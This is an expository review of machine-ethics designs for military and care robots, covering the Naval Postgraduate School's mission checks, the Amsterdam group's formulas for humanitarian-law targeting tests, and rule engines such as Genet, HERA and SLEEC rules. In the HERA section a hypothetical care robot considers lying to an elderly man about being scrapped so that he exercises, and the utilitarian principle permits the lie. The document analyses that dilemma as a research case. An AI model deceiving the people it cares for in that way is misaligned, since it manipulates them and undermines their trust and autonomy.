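In the group's Sailor Overboard scenario, a drone finds a sailor in the water, tracks them until rescuers arrive, and stays out of the way of other ships and aircraft. A simplified version shows what the checks can do. Suppose the drone's only constraint is that it must not be within 500 metres of the rescue helicopter without the commander's permission. The planner attaches this constraint to goals 2 and 4.

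| Goal | Succeed | Fail | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the sailor | Go to 2 | Go to 5 | Not used |
| 2. Hover over the sailor with a light | Go to 5 | Go to 5 | Go to 3 |
| 3. Back away and ask the commander | Go to 4 | Go to 5 | Not used |
| 4. Hover over the sailor, with permission | Go to 5 | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
| 5. Return to the ship | Mission complete | Abort | Not used |

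The drone finds the sailor and hovers overhead. When the helicopter approaches, the drone is about to break the constraint, so it backs away and asks the commander for permission to return. If the commander says yes, it goes back to the sailor. If the commander refuses or doesn't reply within two minutes, goal 3 fails and the drone returns to the ship. If the commander later withdraws permission, the constraint exit from goal 4 also sends the drone back to the ship.

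This mission has only 14 possible routes, and an officer could read them all in a few minutes. But a chain of eight goals, where each goal's three exits all lead to the next goal, has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ routes. The group therefore wants strategic plans to be small enough for a person to test completely, and moves the details of a task to the tactical level.

Suppose the ship has two drones. One has only a downward-facing camera, so it can't tell how far away the helicopter is. The other receives the helicopter's position by radio. Both can execute all five goals, but only the second can identify the constraint, so the rule above excludes the first drone before launch. This is useful because a busy planner could easily have missed the problem.

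The check would not detect that the planner forgot to attach the constraint to goal 1, although the drone might also meet the helicopter while it is searching. The ontology does not determine which goals need which constraints, so the commander who reads the plan has to spot the omission.

### The same step before lethal force

Constraints can also require the robot to consult a commander before it uses lethal force. In one of the 2020 scenarios, robots help a merchant ship that pirates are trying to capture. The robots warn the pirates, but the commander must confirm the pirates' identity and order lethal force before the robots may use it.

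In another scenario, an adversary makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals. A robot that reacts directly to the signals attacks the hospital ship, which is a war crime. If the robot must first correlate the signals with other information and get human authorisation, it instead reports the threat and looks for the real enemy. Brutzman and colleagues wrote both versions of this mission, so the comparison illustrates their argument but doesn't test it. It also assumes that the same trick won't deceive the commander, who may have little information beyond what the robot sends.

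How much this step protects anyone depends on when the commander answers. The 2020 report allows people to authorise critical steps "either in real-time or in advance", and the flow chart could look much the same in both cases. A robot that needs a person to approve each attack during the mission isn't a LAWS in the usual sense. If the commander gives approval before launch, the robot is a LAWS, and the commander has approved the attack without knowing the circumstances in which it will happen.

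### Giving up Prolog, and trouble with OWL

Before the group used flow charts, it wrote the top level of its first vehicle's software in Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof. The vehicle, Phoenix, was an underwater robot about six feet long that went to sea in the mid-1990s. It carried out a mission by trying to prove that there was a way to achieve all its goals.

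Phoenix worked, but the group concluded that nobody can in general prove such a program correct for a given mission. It later tried Prolog for checking missions too, and rejected it as "potentially undecidable", meaning that there may be no procedure that always finishes with a yes or a no. A finite flow chart without loops avoids this, because testers can try every outcome, as the group did for its next vehicle, Aries, in the 2000s. Loops make exhaustive testing harder again. The group at first restricted them and now allows them if they have a time limit. (It still uses Prolog to simulate missions, where the program only follows a fixed flow chart.)

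The group chose the Web Ontology Language (OWL) for the ontology, a standard for describing things so that software can reason about them. OWL suits the web, where no single page contains all the facts, but two of its features make it harder to check a plan.

OWL does not treat a fact as false just because nobody has stated it. Every mission must include at least one goal, but if the planner forgets to list any, the reasoner reports no error and infers that the mission has a goal that nobody has named. The drone with only a camera is a more worrying case. Without a *canIdentify* statement, the reasoner can't conclude that the drone is unable to detect the helicopter, so it finds no contradiction. If the planner also declares that this drone can perform the mission, the reasoner applies the rule that was supposed to catch a missing sensor and infers that the drone *can* detect the helicopter.

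OWL also does not assume that different names refer to different things. Suppose the planner accidentally enters both "Search" and "Return" as the starting goal. The rule allows only one starting goal, so the reasoner may conclude that the two names refer to the same goal.

A planner can work around both problems by stating explicitly that the names are distinct and the lists complete, but must remember to do so every time. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), which compares the data as written with a required pattern. A SHACL check could detect that a mission has no goals or has two starting points. This work was still in progress in 2022, so the proofs were not yet a finished safety check.

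### What the planner still has to settle

Even with a better checking language, the meaning of each constraint stays outside the model. The ontology contains the name of the helicopter constraint and its links to goals and vehicles, but not the 500-metre limit, how the drone measures it, or the signs that the drone is about to get too close. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that people have to describe these separately, in text and diagrams for developers and commanders. They also assume that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise when it is about to breach a constraint.

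The checker treats every constraint as a label, which makes the design easy to combine with any ethical theory but also means the checker can't detect a constraint that misstates the law. For example, a planner could write a rule about hospitals that omits the required warning, and the mission would still pass as long as the vehicle could identify the constraint as written.

The group also assumes that the mission plan resolves any conflict between ethical priorities. In the rescue example, the planner resolved one in the "fail" column of goal 3: if the commander doesn't answer, the helicopter's safety comes before the sailor's light, and the drone goes home. Another planner might send the drone back to the sailor, because losing sight of someone in the water seems worse than a small risk of collision. Both plans would pass the check. Proportionality is harder to settle in the plan, because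 the number of civilians near a target can change after launch. The planner would have to fix a limit in advance or make the robot ask for a decision.

### Trials and adoption

Brutzman and colleagues claim that the "tested operational maturity" of their framework is an advantage. The sea trials support this only in part. The control levels worked on two real vehicles, Phoenix and Aries, but according to the 2020 report neither had ethical constraints in its mission software. The group has run missions with such constraints in simulation, and wrote in the report that it still needed to demonstrate the full method for all of its scenarios. Raytheon Missiles & Defense, part of a large weapons manufacturer, funded the report and employed one of its three authors.

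The report recommends that the Navy build the method into its shared software architecture for unmanned vessels. It also proposes that robots qualify for missions in four levels, as sailors do for their duties. They would start with rescues close to the ship and end with lethal force against an enemy who uses deception. A follow-on project in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman and Blais, 2021) aimed to make mission evaluation repeatable. The group has published its missions and code, but as of 2026 there seems to be no published sea trial of the ethical constraints and no public sign that the Navy has adopted them.

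## Legal tests inside the targeting process

The Naval Postgraduate School's checker can't detect a rule that misstates the law. A third design starts from the content of the law. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) outlines a hypothetical targeting system that applies the tests of international humanitarian law while it is still choosing a target and a weapon. This system discards unlawful options while it still has others to choose from, whereas Arkin's governor mostly acts after the controller has proposed an attack. The three authors work in law and computer science at the University of Amsterdam and at the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague.

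### Why start with the law

States disagree about ethics and policy, but IHL binds all of them. Kwik and colleagues therefore want designers to build in the legal tests first, so that each state can add its own ethical, political and organisational requirements. They think it highly unlikely that every state would join a treaty on AI weapons, so they don't want to wait for one.

The legal tests come first so that later filters can only restrict the weapon further. If the legal tests leave ten possible attacks and a state's policy excludes six, the other four are still lawful. Allies with different policies could share one legal core and test it together. They would not have this common minimum if the weapon were built around one country's ethical theory.

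Another argument is that the lawfulness of a weapon depends on how people use it. Software that is bad at telling military from civilian objects may be acceptable underwater but not in a city. A legal review might have passed Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles for use in places without civilians, but Iraq fired them at Israeli population centres. A review before purchase can't settle whether every later use is lawful, so the tests have to run again for each attack.

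Armed forces already apply these tests when they plan attacks, and several of the tests require estimates of the military advantage and the harm to civilians. A system that contains all the tests can compute both estimates once and use them in every test that needs them. It then can't use one estimate of harm to choose the weapon and a more convenient one to judge proportionality.

The formulas follow Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which some states have not joined, so the claim that this law is universal needs a qualification. Kwik and colleagues rely mainly on customary law, which binds those states to distinction and proportionality too. That seems a good answer about which duties exist, though states can still disagree about how strict those duties are.

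### Where each test belongs

The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps from a commander's general aim to an attack. Kwik and colleagues use the American and NATO version and place the legal tests in it as follows.

| Step | What happens | Legal tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal analysis | The commander works out what the operation should achieve | None, but the goals affect how much each target is worth |
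| 2. Target analysis | Staff identify possible targets and the risk to civilians | Distinction; choice of the less harmful target if several offer a similar advantage |
| 3. Capability analysis | Staff compare weapons and ways of using them | Proportionality; minimisation of harm; exclusion of illegal weapons |
| 4. Capability assignment | The commander matches weapons to targets and passes on the order | The earlier tests again, in more detail; warning civilians where reasonable |
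| 5. Execution | Forces carry out the attack | The same tests until the attack can't be undone; cancellation if an assumption turns out to be wrong |
| 6. Assessment | Staff record the results and the damage | Duty to prevent and punish violations, which may require records |

The software does not have to follow this order, and it can run most of the tests in parallel. A commander can also delegate a single test and do the rest personally, so a smart missile might check only proportionality. The published lists of modules include none for warning civilians, so a person or another system would have to give the warnings.

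### A learned part and an explicit part

Kwik and colleagues divide the system into a "cognitive" part, which predicts and scores the effects of each possible attack, and a "reasoning" part, which applies the legal tests. Designers can build much of the cognitive part with machine learning. They write the reasoning part as explicit formulas, which a lawyer or investigator can read. The process has six steps.

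1. The system lists the available attacks. Each is a combination of a target, a weapon, a time and a method of delivery.
2. It predicts the possible results of each attack and their probabilities.
3. It scores each result for military advantage and for harm to civilians.
4. It averages the scores, giving more weight to likelier results.
5. The reasoning part applies the three formulas below, the commander's minimum goals, and treaty limits on weapons. An attack has to pass everything.
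6. The system ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage.

The averaging step uses the standard formula for an expected value:

$$E_v(d) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid s,d)\; v(r)$$

Here $d$ is an attack, $s$ is the situation, $r$ is a possible result, $p(r \mid s,d)$ is the probability of that result, and $v(r)$ is its score. Suppose an attack on a bridge has an 80% chance of destroying it harmlessly (advantage 10, harm 0) and a 20% chance of hitting a house instead (advantage 0, harm 10). The expected advantage is 8 and the expected harm is 2. The tests use only these two averages, so they treat this attack the same as one that is certain to produce advantage 8 and harm 2.

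The argument for allowing machine learning in the cognitive part is that IHL requires transparency about the legal tests but sets no rigid standard for how commanders estimate advantage and harm. Lawyers often call these estimates qualitative and subjective. Learned methods also adapt better to a complicated battlefield than hand-written rules do.

The split makes the system easier to inspect, though less than it might seem. A log could record a harm score of 4, an advantage score of 10, and a ratio of 0.4, which is under the limit of 0.5, and anyone could check the division. But an investigator would mostly want to know why the system scored the harm as 4, and that score may come from a neural network that is hard to inspect.

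### The three formulas

Let $D$ be the set of available attacks, and let $D_x$ and $D_y$ be any two of them. Let $MA_x$ be the military advantage expected from $D_x$, and let $IH_x$ be the incidental harm to civilians expected from it.

If several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) of the Protocol requires the attacker to choose the one that is likely to endanger civilians least. Kwik and colleagues write this for every pair of attacks as

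$$\text{if } MA_x \approx MA_y \,\land\, IH_x < IH_y \ \text{ then select } D_x \ \text{ else select } D_y$$

where $\approx$ means "roughly equal". For proportionality, they set a threshold $p$, the most harm that the system accepts per unit of advantage:

$$\text{if } \frac{IH_x}{MA_x} \le p \ \text{ then } D_x \text{ is legal, else } D_x \text{ is illegal}$$

For harm minimisation, the system selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage:

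$$\text{if } \exists D_y \in D \;\; \forall D_x \in D \setminus \{D_y\}: \; \frac{IH_y}{MA_y} < \frac{IH_x}{MA_x} \ \text{ then select } D_y$$

This says that if some attack $D_y$ has a lower ratio than every other attack in the set, the system should select it.

Four invented attacks are enough to test the formulas. The threshold $p$ is 0.5.

| Attack | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage | Proportionate? |
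|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| L | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | No |
| M | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| N | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes, just |

The first comparison is between K and L, with K as $D_x$. K is better on both counts, but its advantage of 10 is not similar to L's advantage of 2, so the condition in the Article 57(3) formula is false and the "else" branch selects L. With L as $D_x$ instead, the formula selects K. Article 57(3) does not apply to two targets with such different advantages, so the formula should not select either. The proportionality test would still reject L, so the whole system would probably hold fire rather than carry out the worse attack. Deleting the "else" branch and using the rule only to reject attacks would fix the problem.

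The proportionality formula works as intended with these numbers. However, it divides by the advantage, so it is undefined when the advantage is zero. Using one ratio for every case also builds in moral assumptions.

A deeper problem is that the minimisation formula minimises the ratio of harm to advantage rather than harm itself. It selects the less harmful of two attacks only if harm falls by a larger percentage than advantage. If only M and N are available, the formula selects M, because N does 75% less harm but brings 80% less advantage.

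There is a reasonable legal defence for choosing M, but the law only permits a commander to prefer it, while the formula requires it. The legal duty is to take *feasible* precautions. Kwik and colleagues point out that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage, and losing 80% of it could well be too much. Under the formula, however, N fails the test, so the harm minimisation filter removes it even if the commander wants the less harmful attack.

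The formula also compares attacks on different targets, whereas the legal duty, as Kwik and colleagues describe it, is to compare weapons, timing and methods of delivery. Suppose the system can attack a remote depot (advantage 3, harm 0.1) or a bridge (advantage 10, harm 2). The depot has the lower ratio of harm to advantage, so the bridge fails the minimisation test, even if no other way of attacking it would do less harm. If the commander's goals require an advantage of at least 5, the depot is ruled out as well and no attack is left. This mistake is safe for civilians, but armed forces are unlikely to keep using a system that often holds fire without a legal reason. Running the minimisation test separately for each target would avoid it.

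### What the authors claim for the design

Kwik and colleagues call their aim exploratory. They want to show that, purely from a programming perspective, the legal tests could be built into a weapon. Their design is deliberately optimistic, and they take no position on how to build the modules in detail or whether such a system is feasible. They concede that some tasks, such as telling combatants from civilians, may remain very difficult, but they expect easier ones, such as telling military from civilian aircraft, to become feasible soon. They present the first and third formulas as comparisons between two options, and they leave the formal and legal verification of the tests to later work.

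This is a fair defence of the general structure. A misplaced "else" doesn't refute the claim that a program can contain these tests, or that the paper identifies most of the inputs. The errors even support the decision to keep the tests explicit, since a reader can find them by hand in a few minutes, which wouldn't be possible with a neural network. But the paper also offers the framework as a guideline for people building such systems now, and a programmer who copied the formulas would copy the errors too.

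### What the later papers changed

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) revises the design by adding a distinction module, which removes unlawful targets before the system predicts any results. The 2022 paper discussed distinction but did not list a module for it. Zurek and colleagues assume for the sake of the article that the module works, though they say it would need sophisticated recognition software in practice.

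They also replace incidental harm, $IH$, with a score for civilian well-being, $Civ$, that rises as harm falls. They call the score "inversely proportional" to harm. Taken literally, and with the constant of proportionality set to 1 for convenience, this means $Civ = 1/IH$. The substitution changes all three formulas.

The new Article 57(3) test rejects an attack only if another one has the same advantage and a better civilian score. K and L now both pass, which fixes the "else" branch. But the test requires advantages to be equal rather than roughly equal, so it no longer compares two attacks with advantages of 7.31 and 7.32. With scores this precise, it would rarely reject an attack, and a designer would have to restore the tolerance.

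The new minimisation test selects the attack with the highest product of advantage and civilian score. This product is the reciprocal of the old ratio, so M (10 × ¼ = 2.5) still beats N (2 × 1 = 2). The new test handles ties better, since two attacks that tie for the best score now both pass, whereas in the 2022 version both failed.

The proportionality test has become worse. In the new version, an attack passes if

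$$MA_x \le p \cdot Civ_x$$

so a *greater* military advantage makes it harder to pass. K and N do the same harm, which gives both a civilian score of 1. If $p$ is now 5, N passes with an advantage of 2 and K fails with an advantage of 10. The article describes the legal rule correctly in words, so this is probably a slip made when the authors switched from harm to well-being. The old rule in the new terms would be $MA_x \cdot Civ_x \ge 1/p$.

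Averaging the new score can also hide risk. One attack might be certain to cause harm of 2, while another has equal chances of causing harm of 1 or 9. The second causes harm of 5 on average, but its average civilian score is (1/1 + 1/9) ÷ 2, or about 0.56, while the first attack's score is 1/2, or 0.5. The system would therefore rate the second attack as better for civilians. A different scale would avoid this.

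*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (Zurek, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues, 2022) presents a formal model and an experimental verification of a system that controls compliance. Such an experiment can show that the tests give the intended verdicts once the scores are available, but not whether anyone can produce sound scores. The 2023 article, published two months later, still lists an experiment on that question as future work. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024), another position paper, discusses how to combine the uncertainty present in every attack with the scoring of its results.

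### How people's judgements become scores

One of the two ways to produce the scores is a written formula that uses the weapon's characteristics and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings. Zurek and colleagues say that current systems use something like this.

The second way to score results is to learn from people's judgements. Annotators read descriptions of possible results and give each one a number for military advantage, another for civilian well-being, and perhaps others for narrower values, such as ground gained. A regression algorithm then finds a function that fits these numbers, and the system uses that function to score results that nobody has labelled. Zurek and colleagues suggest collecting the judgements with a method adapted from online democratic deliberation.

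Some of these judgements are easy, since every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten. It is much less clear whether the death of a health worker is worse than that of a farmer, or whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. Zurek and colleagues accept that equally reasonable commanders could reach different conclusions about attacking an enemy headquarters meeting in either building.

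Neither of the two main papers gives a rule for combining annotators' scores when they differ. An ordinary regression learns something close to their average. Suppose one annotator gives the destruction of the museum a harm score of 2 and another gives it 8, while the advantage is 10 and the threshold $p$ in the 2022 formula is 0.5. The formula then allows a harm score of at most 5, so the attack is lawful by the first score and unlawful by the second. The average is exactly 5, so the attack passes. If a third annotator also says 8, the average rises to 6 and the attack fails. The verdict therefore depends on which annotators the developers happened to ask, and the log would contain only the final score, not the disagreement.

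Averaging the scores has some legal support. The standard in IHL is how a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances would value the harm and the advantage, which allows a range of answers. If 2 and 8 are both reasonable scores, 5 probably is too.

However, this works only if the annotators use the scale in the same way. Two annotators who are equally concerned about a harm may score it 4 and 8. The threshold $p$ also has no meaning apart from the scale. If a new group of annotators scores all harm half as high, the same $p$ permits twice as much actual harm. And if "no harm" is scored 1 rather than 0, a harmless attack with an advantage of 1 has a ratio of 1 and fails at a threshold of 0.5. A state would therefore have to choose its annotators, their instructions and its threshold together.

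Designers could also keep the annotators' disagreement instead of averaging their scores. The system could require an attack to pass on the most severe annotator's score, or refer it to a person whenever the scores lead to different verdicts. The first option would suit a cautious state but could let one extreme annotator block nearly every attack. The second needs a working radio link and enough time for someone to answer.

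### Whether to use numbers at all

Chatham House's *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018) states that an attacker has to give the expected civilian harm a value or weight to balance it against the military advantage, and that the word "excessive" is broad but not indeterminate. The weight doesn't have to be a number, and commanders usually compare the two without calculating a ratio.

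*Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022) presents a weighting model for software that advises commanders. It also raises problems with explaining the model's results and with the standard of the "reasonable commander". Taylor Woodcock, who co-wrote the paper, later studied how such software affects legal reasoning and concluded that it cannot currently make the contextual and qualitative judgements that proportionality requires, the Asser Institute (2023) reported. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, warns that these tools may reduce proportionality to a numerical computation that displaces their users' own judgement.

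Zurek and colleagues concede much of this. They call the scoring the key technical and moral challenge, and perhaps the most controversial element of their approach. One answer they give is to let a commander do the scoring, so that the software only predicts results and applies the formulas. This is easier to defend, but if the commander scores the predicted results before launch, those predictions may be hours old when the weapon attacks. Their other answer is to let the system do the scoring. They argue that people still influence the scores indirectly, through the formulas they write or the examples they label, but leave open whether this counts as human control.

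A simpler numerical method avoids scoring each attack. *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023) discusses a "price tag" approach for conventional wars of attrition, in which people decide in advance how much collateral damage is acceptable for each type of military hardware. The article argues that this would allow acceptable compliance in many combat environments if armed forces combined it with two other methods: using the weapons where there are no civilians, and having commanders judge proportionality beforehand for particular strikes. A price tag is much easier to inspect than a learned score, since a lawyer can read the whole list. But the limit for a tank stays the same until someone changes it, even though a tank about to break through a defensive line is worth far more than the same tank in a repair yard.

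## Rule engines that accept any ethical theory

The Amsterdam group builds the law into the weapon and lets each state add its own ethics on top. Other designers build in neither law nor moral theory, and let the user load a theory into the engine. Most of this work is on civilian machines such as care robots and smart homes, so its test cases involve lying, drinking and medical treatment rather than war.

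### Why load a theory like a file

Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, argue that a machine with one built-in theory is bound to act against the views of people who hold another. They imagine a kitchen robot whose obese owner asks for another batch of muffins. An egoist robot bakes them because the owner wants them, while a utilitarian robot refuses because society will pay for the health care. Some people will object to any theory the manufacturer picks, but the manufacturer doesn't have to pick one if the owner can change it.

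An engine can also apply several theories at once. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) points out that an action permitted by several theories is likely to be acceptable to more people. If the theories disagree, the robot can pause and ask a person. A robot with a single theory can't detect that its verdict is controversial. The ability to detect such disagreement may be the most useful feature for a weapon, since disagreement between respectable theories is a good reason to hold fire.

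An engine that derives its verdicts from general principles also has engineering advantages. It can be reused, and when a verdict looks wrong, someone can check whether the fault lies in the facts, the values or the principle. Many earlier programs instead contained the moral verdict from the start. In one, the programmer declares that a certain action amounts to intentional killing, and a rule then forbids intentional killing. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) objects that such a program does no moral reasoning and that every new scenario needs a new program.

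Allies with different ethics would only have to agree on a file format, and each could write and defend its own file. (Whether a format can really treat all theories equally is a harder question.)

### A form that any theory can fill in

Rautenbach and Keet designed such a format, called Genet, with three layers. The top layer is a blank form for ethical theories. The middle layer contains base theories, such as utilitarianism, which are partly completed copies of the form. The bottom layer contains the versions that particular people, families or businesses hold, with every remaining field filled in.

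| Field | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Names | The base theory and the holder's version, such as "Mia's Kantianism" |
| Agent | The person, family or business for whom the machine reasons, but never the machine itself |
| Patient kinds | Who or what counts morally: humans, other animals, nature, other sentient beings (at least one) |
| Influence thresholds | Two percentages that set how seriously to take requests from people affected by drink or drugs, or by events such as a bereavement |
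| Consequentiality | True if the theory judges consequences, false if it judges acts |
| Principles | One or more entries, each with a moral value (good or bad), a subject (the agent, others or both) and a short label such as "lie" |

The utilitarian base theory has five principles, one for each level of the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Someone who holds the theory but doesn't value love can delete the principle about love but can't add new ones. Egoism has the same five principles, except that only the agent's needs count. Christian divine command theory has six principles based on the Ten Commandments, and a sect can add to them but not delete any. Kantianism has two, and nobody can change them. A complete file takes only a few kilobytes.

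The files are small because they leave a lot out. For example, the file doesn't define the label "kill". In the trolley problem, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one worker. Rautenbach and Keet conclude that divine command theory forbids diverting the train, because that would be killing. They reach this result by counting only direct killing, a choice they made outside the file. An engine that also counted letting people die as killing could load the same file and forbid both options.

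The published format also doesn't enforce its own limits. Its description restricts which principles a holder may change, but the printed schema (the template that software uses to check a file) has no field for these restrictions. The schema would accept a file called "Kantianism" whose only principle was that lying is good.

A more serious problem for military use is that Genet's principles can't have exceptions. Rautenbach and Keet left exceptions out on purpose because they think one leads to another until the principle is useless. But the IHL rule on hospitals has an exception, and a designer would have to hide it inside a label.

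Nobody seems to have run Genet on a robot. Rautenbach and Keet call it a "static modelling definition only", and worked out their examples by hand. In one example, an injured alcoholic called Mia is already drunk and asks her care robot for another drink. The robot refuses if it has an egoist file, because drink harms Mia, but serves her if it has a Kantian file, because refusing would treat her as a mere means to the robot's goal of healing her. Another reader of Kant could easily argue the opposite, and the file wouldn't settle which reading is right.

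### Separating what happens from what is good and what is right

Berreby and colleagues wrote a working program in Answer Set Programming, in which the programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds the conclusions that follow from them. They divided its reasoning into four models.

1. The action model contains the starting facts and the effects of each action. It simulates every option separately.
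2. The causal model works out which later events each action led to.
3. The model of the Good scores those events. The user decides what is valuable, for example helpfulness or respect for rights.
4. The model of the Right uses the causes, and often the scores, to classify each action as permissible or impermissible.

The first two models contain no ethics, so a user can replace either of the others and keep the rest. The score of an event $e$ is

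$$w(e) = \sum_{\text{good effects}} n\,g\,m \;-\; \sum_{\text{bad effects}} n\,g\,m$$

where $n$ is the number of people affected, $g$ is the weight of their group (children might count for more than adults), and $m$ is the weight of the value or right at stake.

The test case is a doctor with three experimental treatments for a terrible disease. Out of every 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. The rest stay ill. Thirty of the patients Gamma cures survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

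Berreby and colleagues ran eight principles on this case, first with helpfulness as the good and then with respect for the right to life. The table gives the results for three of the principles, along with the total scores the formula produces when all weights are 1.

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good = helpfulness:** total score | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| Act utilitarianism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
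| Double effect | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Ban on killing | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| **Good = right to life:** total score | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Act utilitarianism | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Ban on killing | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Act utilitarianism permits only the action with the best total. Its choice switches from Gamma to Alpha under the rights model, although the principle hasn't changed, because that model counts as good any event that affects people without violating their right to life. Patients who stay ill now score as highly as patients who recover, so Alpha, the treatment with the fewest deaths, wins even though it cures hardly anyone. Loading "utilitarianism" therefore does little to determine the choice until someone also loads an account of what is good.

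The program's version of Kant is also odd. It forbids any action that affects people in a way that wasn't its aim, and it counts patients who stay ill as affected. It would forbid giving a harmless drug that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged. Berreby and colleagues do say that theirs is only one of many possible translations of these theories.

The program permits any action that no rule forbids. One condition of double effect is that the harm must be proportionate, and the program tests this by looking up the result of another rule. The printed code misspells that rule's name, so the condition as printed could never forbid anything. The program that produced the results must have had the right name, since only this condition could have forbidden Alpha. But in a weapon that worked the same way, one misspelt name could remove a prohibition, and people might not notice until the weapon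 had done something terrible.

The framework also shows that some theories need more information than others. A ban on killing can be applied to a single action, but act utilitarianism requires comparing every available option. Arkin's governor receives one proposed attack at a time, so it couldn't use act utilitarianism unless the controller also sent it the alternatives. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) describes a later design of the same kind, which extends the approach to multiple and simultaneous actions and to omissions.

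### One dilemma under two theories

Lindner and colleagues wrote HERA, a software library that applies several ethical principles to one description of a situation. The description, called a causal agency model, lists the possible actions, their consequences, the equations that connect them, what the agent intends by each action, and a number for how good or bad each item is. Each principle is a logical formula, and the software checks whether an action satisfies it.

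One of their dilemmas is about a care robot that is supposed to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. He won't, so the robot considers telling him that its owners will send it to the junkyard if he doesn't. This is a lie, but it would work. The model is a simple chain:

$$\text{lie} \to \text{false belief} \to \text{motivation} \to \text{exercise} \to \text{health}$$

The false belief is worth −1, good health +5 and poor health −5.

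The utilitarian principle adds up the values. Lying gives −1 + 5 = 4 and not lying gives −5, so the principle permits lying and forbids not lying.

The principle of double effect has five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral. In this model lying is neutral, because all the badness is in the false belief.
2. The robot intends nothing bad. It intends only Mr Smith's health.
3. It intends something good. Health is good.
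4. Nothing bad is a means to something good. This condition fails.
5. The consequences are good overall. They add up to 4.

To test the fourth condition, the software sets the false belief to "false" and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Mr Smith then has no motivation, doesn't exercise and isn't healthy. Since his health depends on the false belief, the belief is a means to it, and double effect forbids the lie. The two theories use the same facts and numbers but reach different verdicts, because the utilitarian principle depends only on total utility, while double effect also restricts the means the robot may use.

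A third principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, forbids an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. It permits both lying and not lying. A robot loaded with all three principles would have good reason to ask a person, and HERA can show that person which condition failed.

The paper is less clear about whether double effect permits doing nothing. In the text, the principle permits the robot to refrain from lying, but the summary of results marks it as not applicable. Applied literally, the five conditions would forbid refraining, because refraining has no intended good consequence. For a weapon, refraining means holding fire, so this would have to be settled before a weapon could use the principle.

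HERA's test for causes can also give surprising results. In another dilemma, a boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. Double effect permits this because he would have drowned anyway, so the throw doesn't count as a cause of his death. By the same logic, if two aircraft bombed an occupied building at the same moment, neither would count as a cause of the deaths inside. The paper mentions more elaborate definitions of causation but describes them as unnecessary for its purposes.

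The library can also handle uncertainty about values. In a deliberately silly example, the robot doesn't know whether baking a cake or killing three people is good or bad, and it updates its beliefs when people praise or condemn something. After one person praises a cake and another condemns killing, its confidence that killing is permissible under the utilitarian principle falls from 50% to 20%. A 20% chance is too low for an armed robot to act on, but someone would have to decide where to set the threshold.

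People have to build HERA's causal models by hand, which Lindner and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, adds that the robot can't revise its causal graph when circumstances change. A care home may be predictable enough for a fixed model to work, but a weapon would need a new model for each attack and might have only a few seconds to build it.

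### An ethical layer on top of the robot

Simulation is one way to avoid writing every model by hand. Nallur describes an experiment by Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield with a small humanoid robot. Its control software had the usual three layers, much like those of the Naval Postgraduate School's vehicles, and they added a fourth, ethical layer. Every few seconds, this layer simulated what would happen if the robot continued its plan, and it gave a large negative score to outcomes that broke a rule. If the predicted outcome was bad enough, the layer interrupted the plan and set a new goal.

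The rules in the experiment were the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm through inaction. Since the layer predicts what others nearby will do and can set new goals, it can make the robot step in to prevent harm, which Arkin's governor can't do.

In principle, a user could load a different theory by changing the scores. But in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the builders of one such consequence engine explain that they could build a consequentialist robot because a simulation can estimate consequences. They found it much harder to see how to build one that used duty-based or virtue ethics. The scores are also fragile. Nallur warns that a tiny change in the code, even a typo that the computer accepts, could completely reverse the robot's priorities, and he sees no way to check them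 except through careful, expensive experiments.

### Rules with exceptions and contexts

Another approach is to give the machine rules that people have agreed on, without an ethical theory. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for writing such rules, called SLEEC rules because they are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. Rule writers start with general principles such as privacy and dignity, compare them with what the robot can do, and draft simple rules. They then add exceptions until the experts and the people affected have no more concerns.

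De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine of these rules for a robot that looks after diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. One of them, for training sessions, goes roughly like this:

- If the patient isn't exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case encourage them,
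- unless the robot has already encouraged them, in which case ask what they want to do,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

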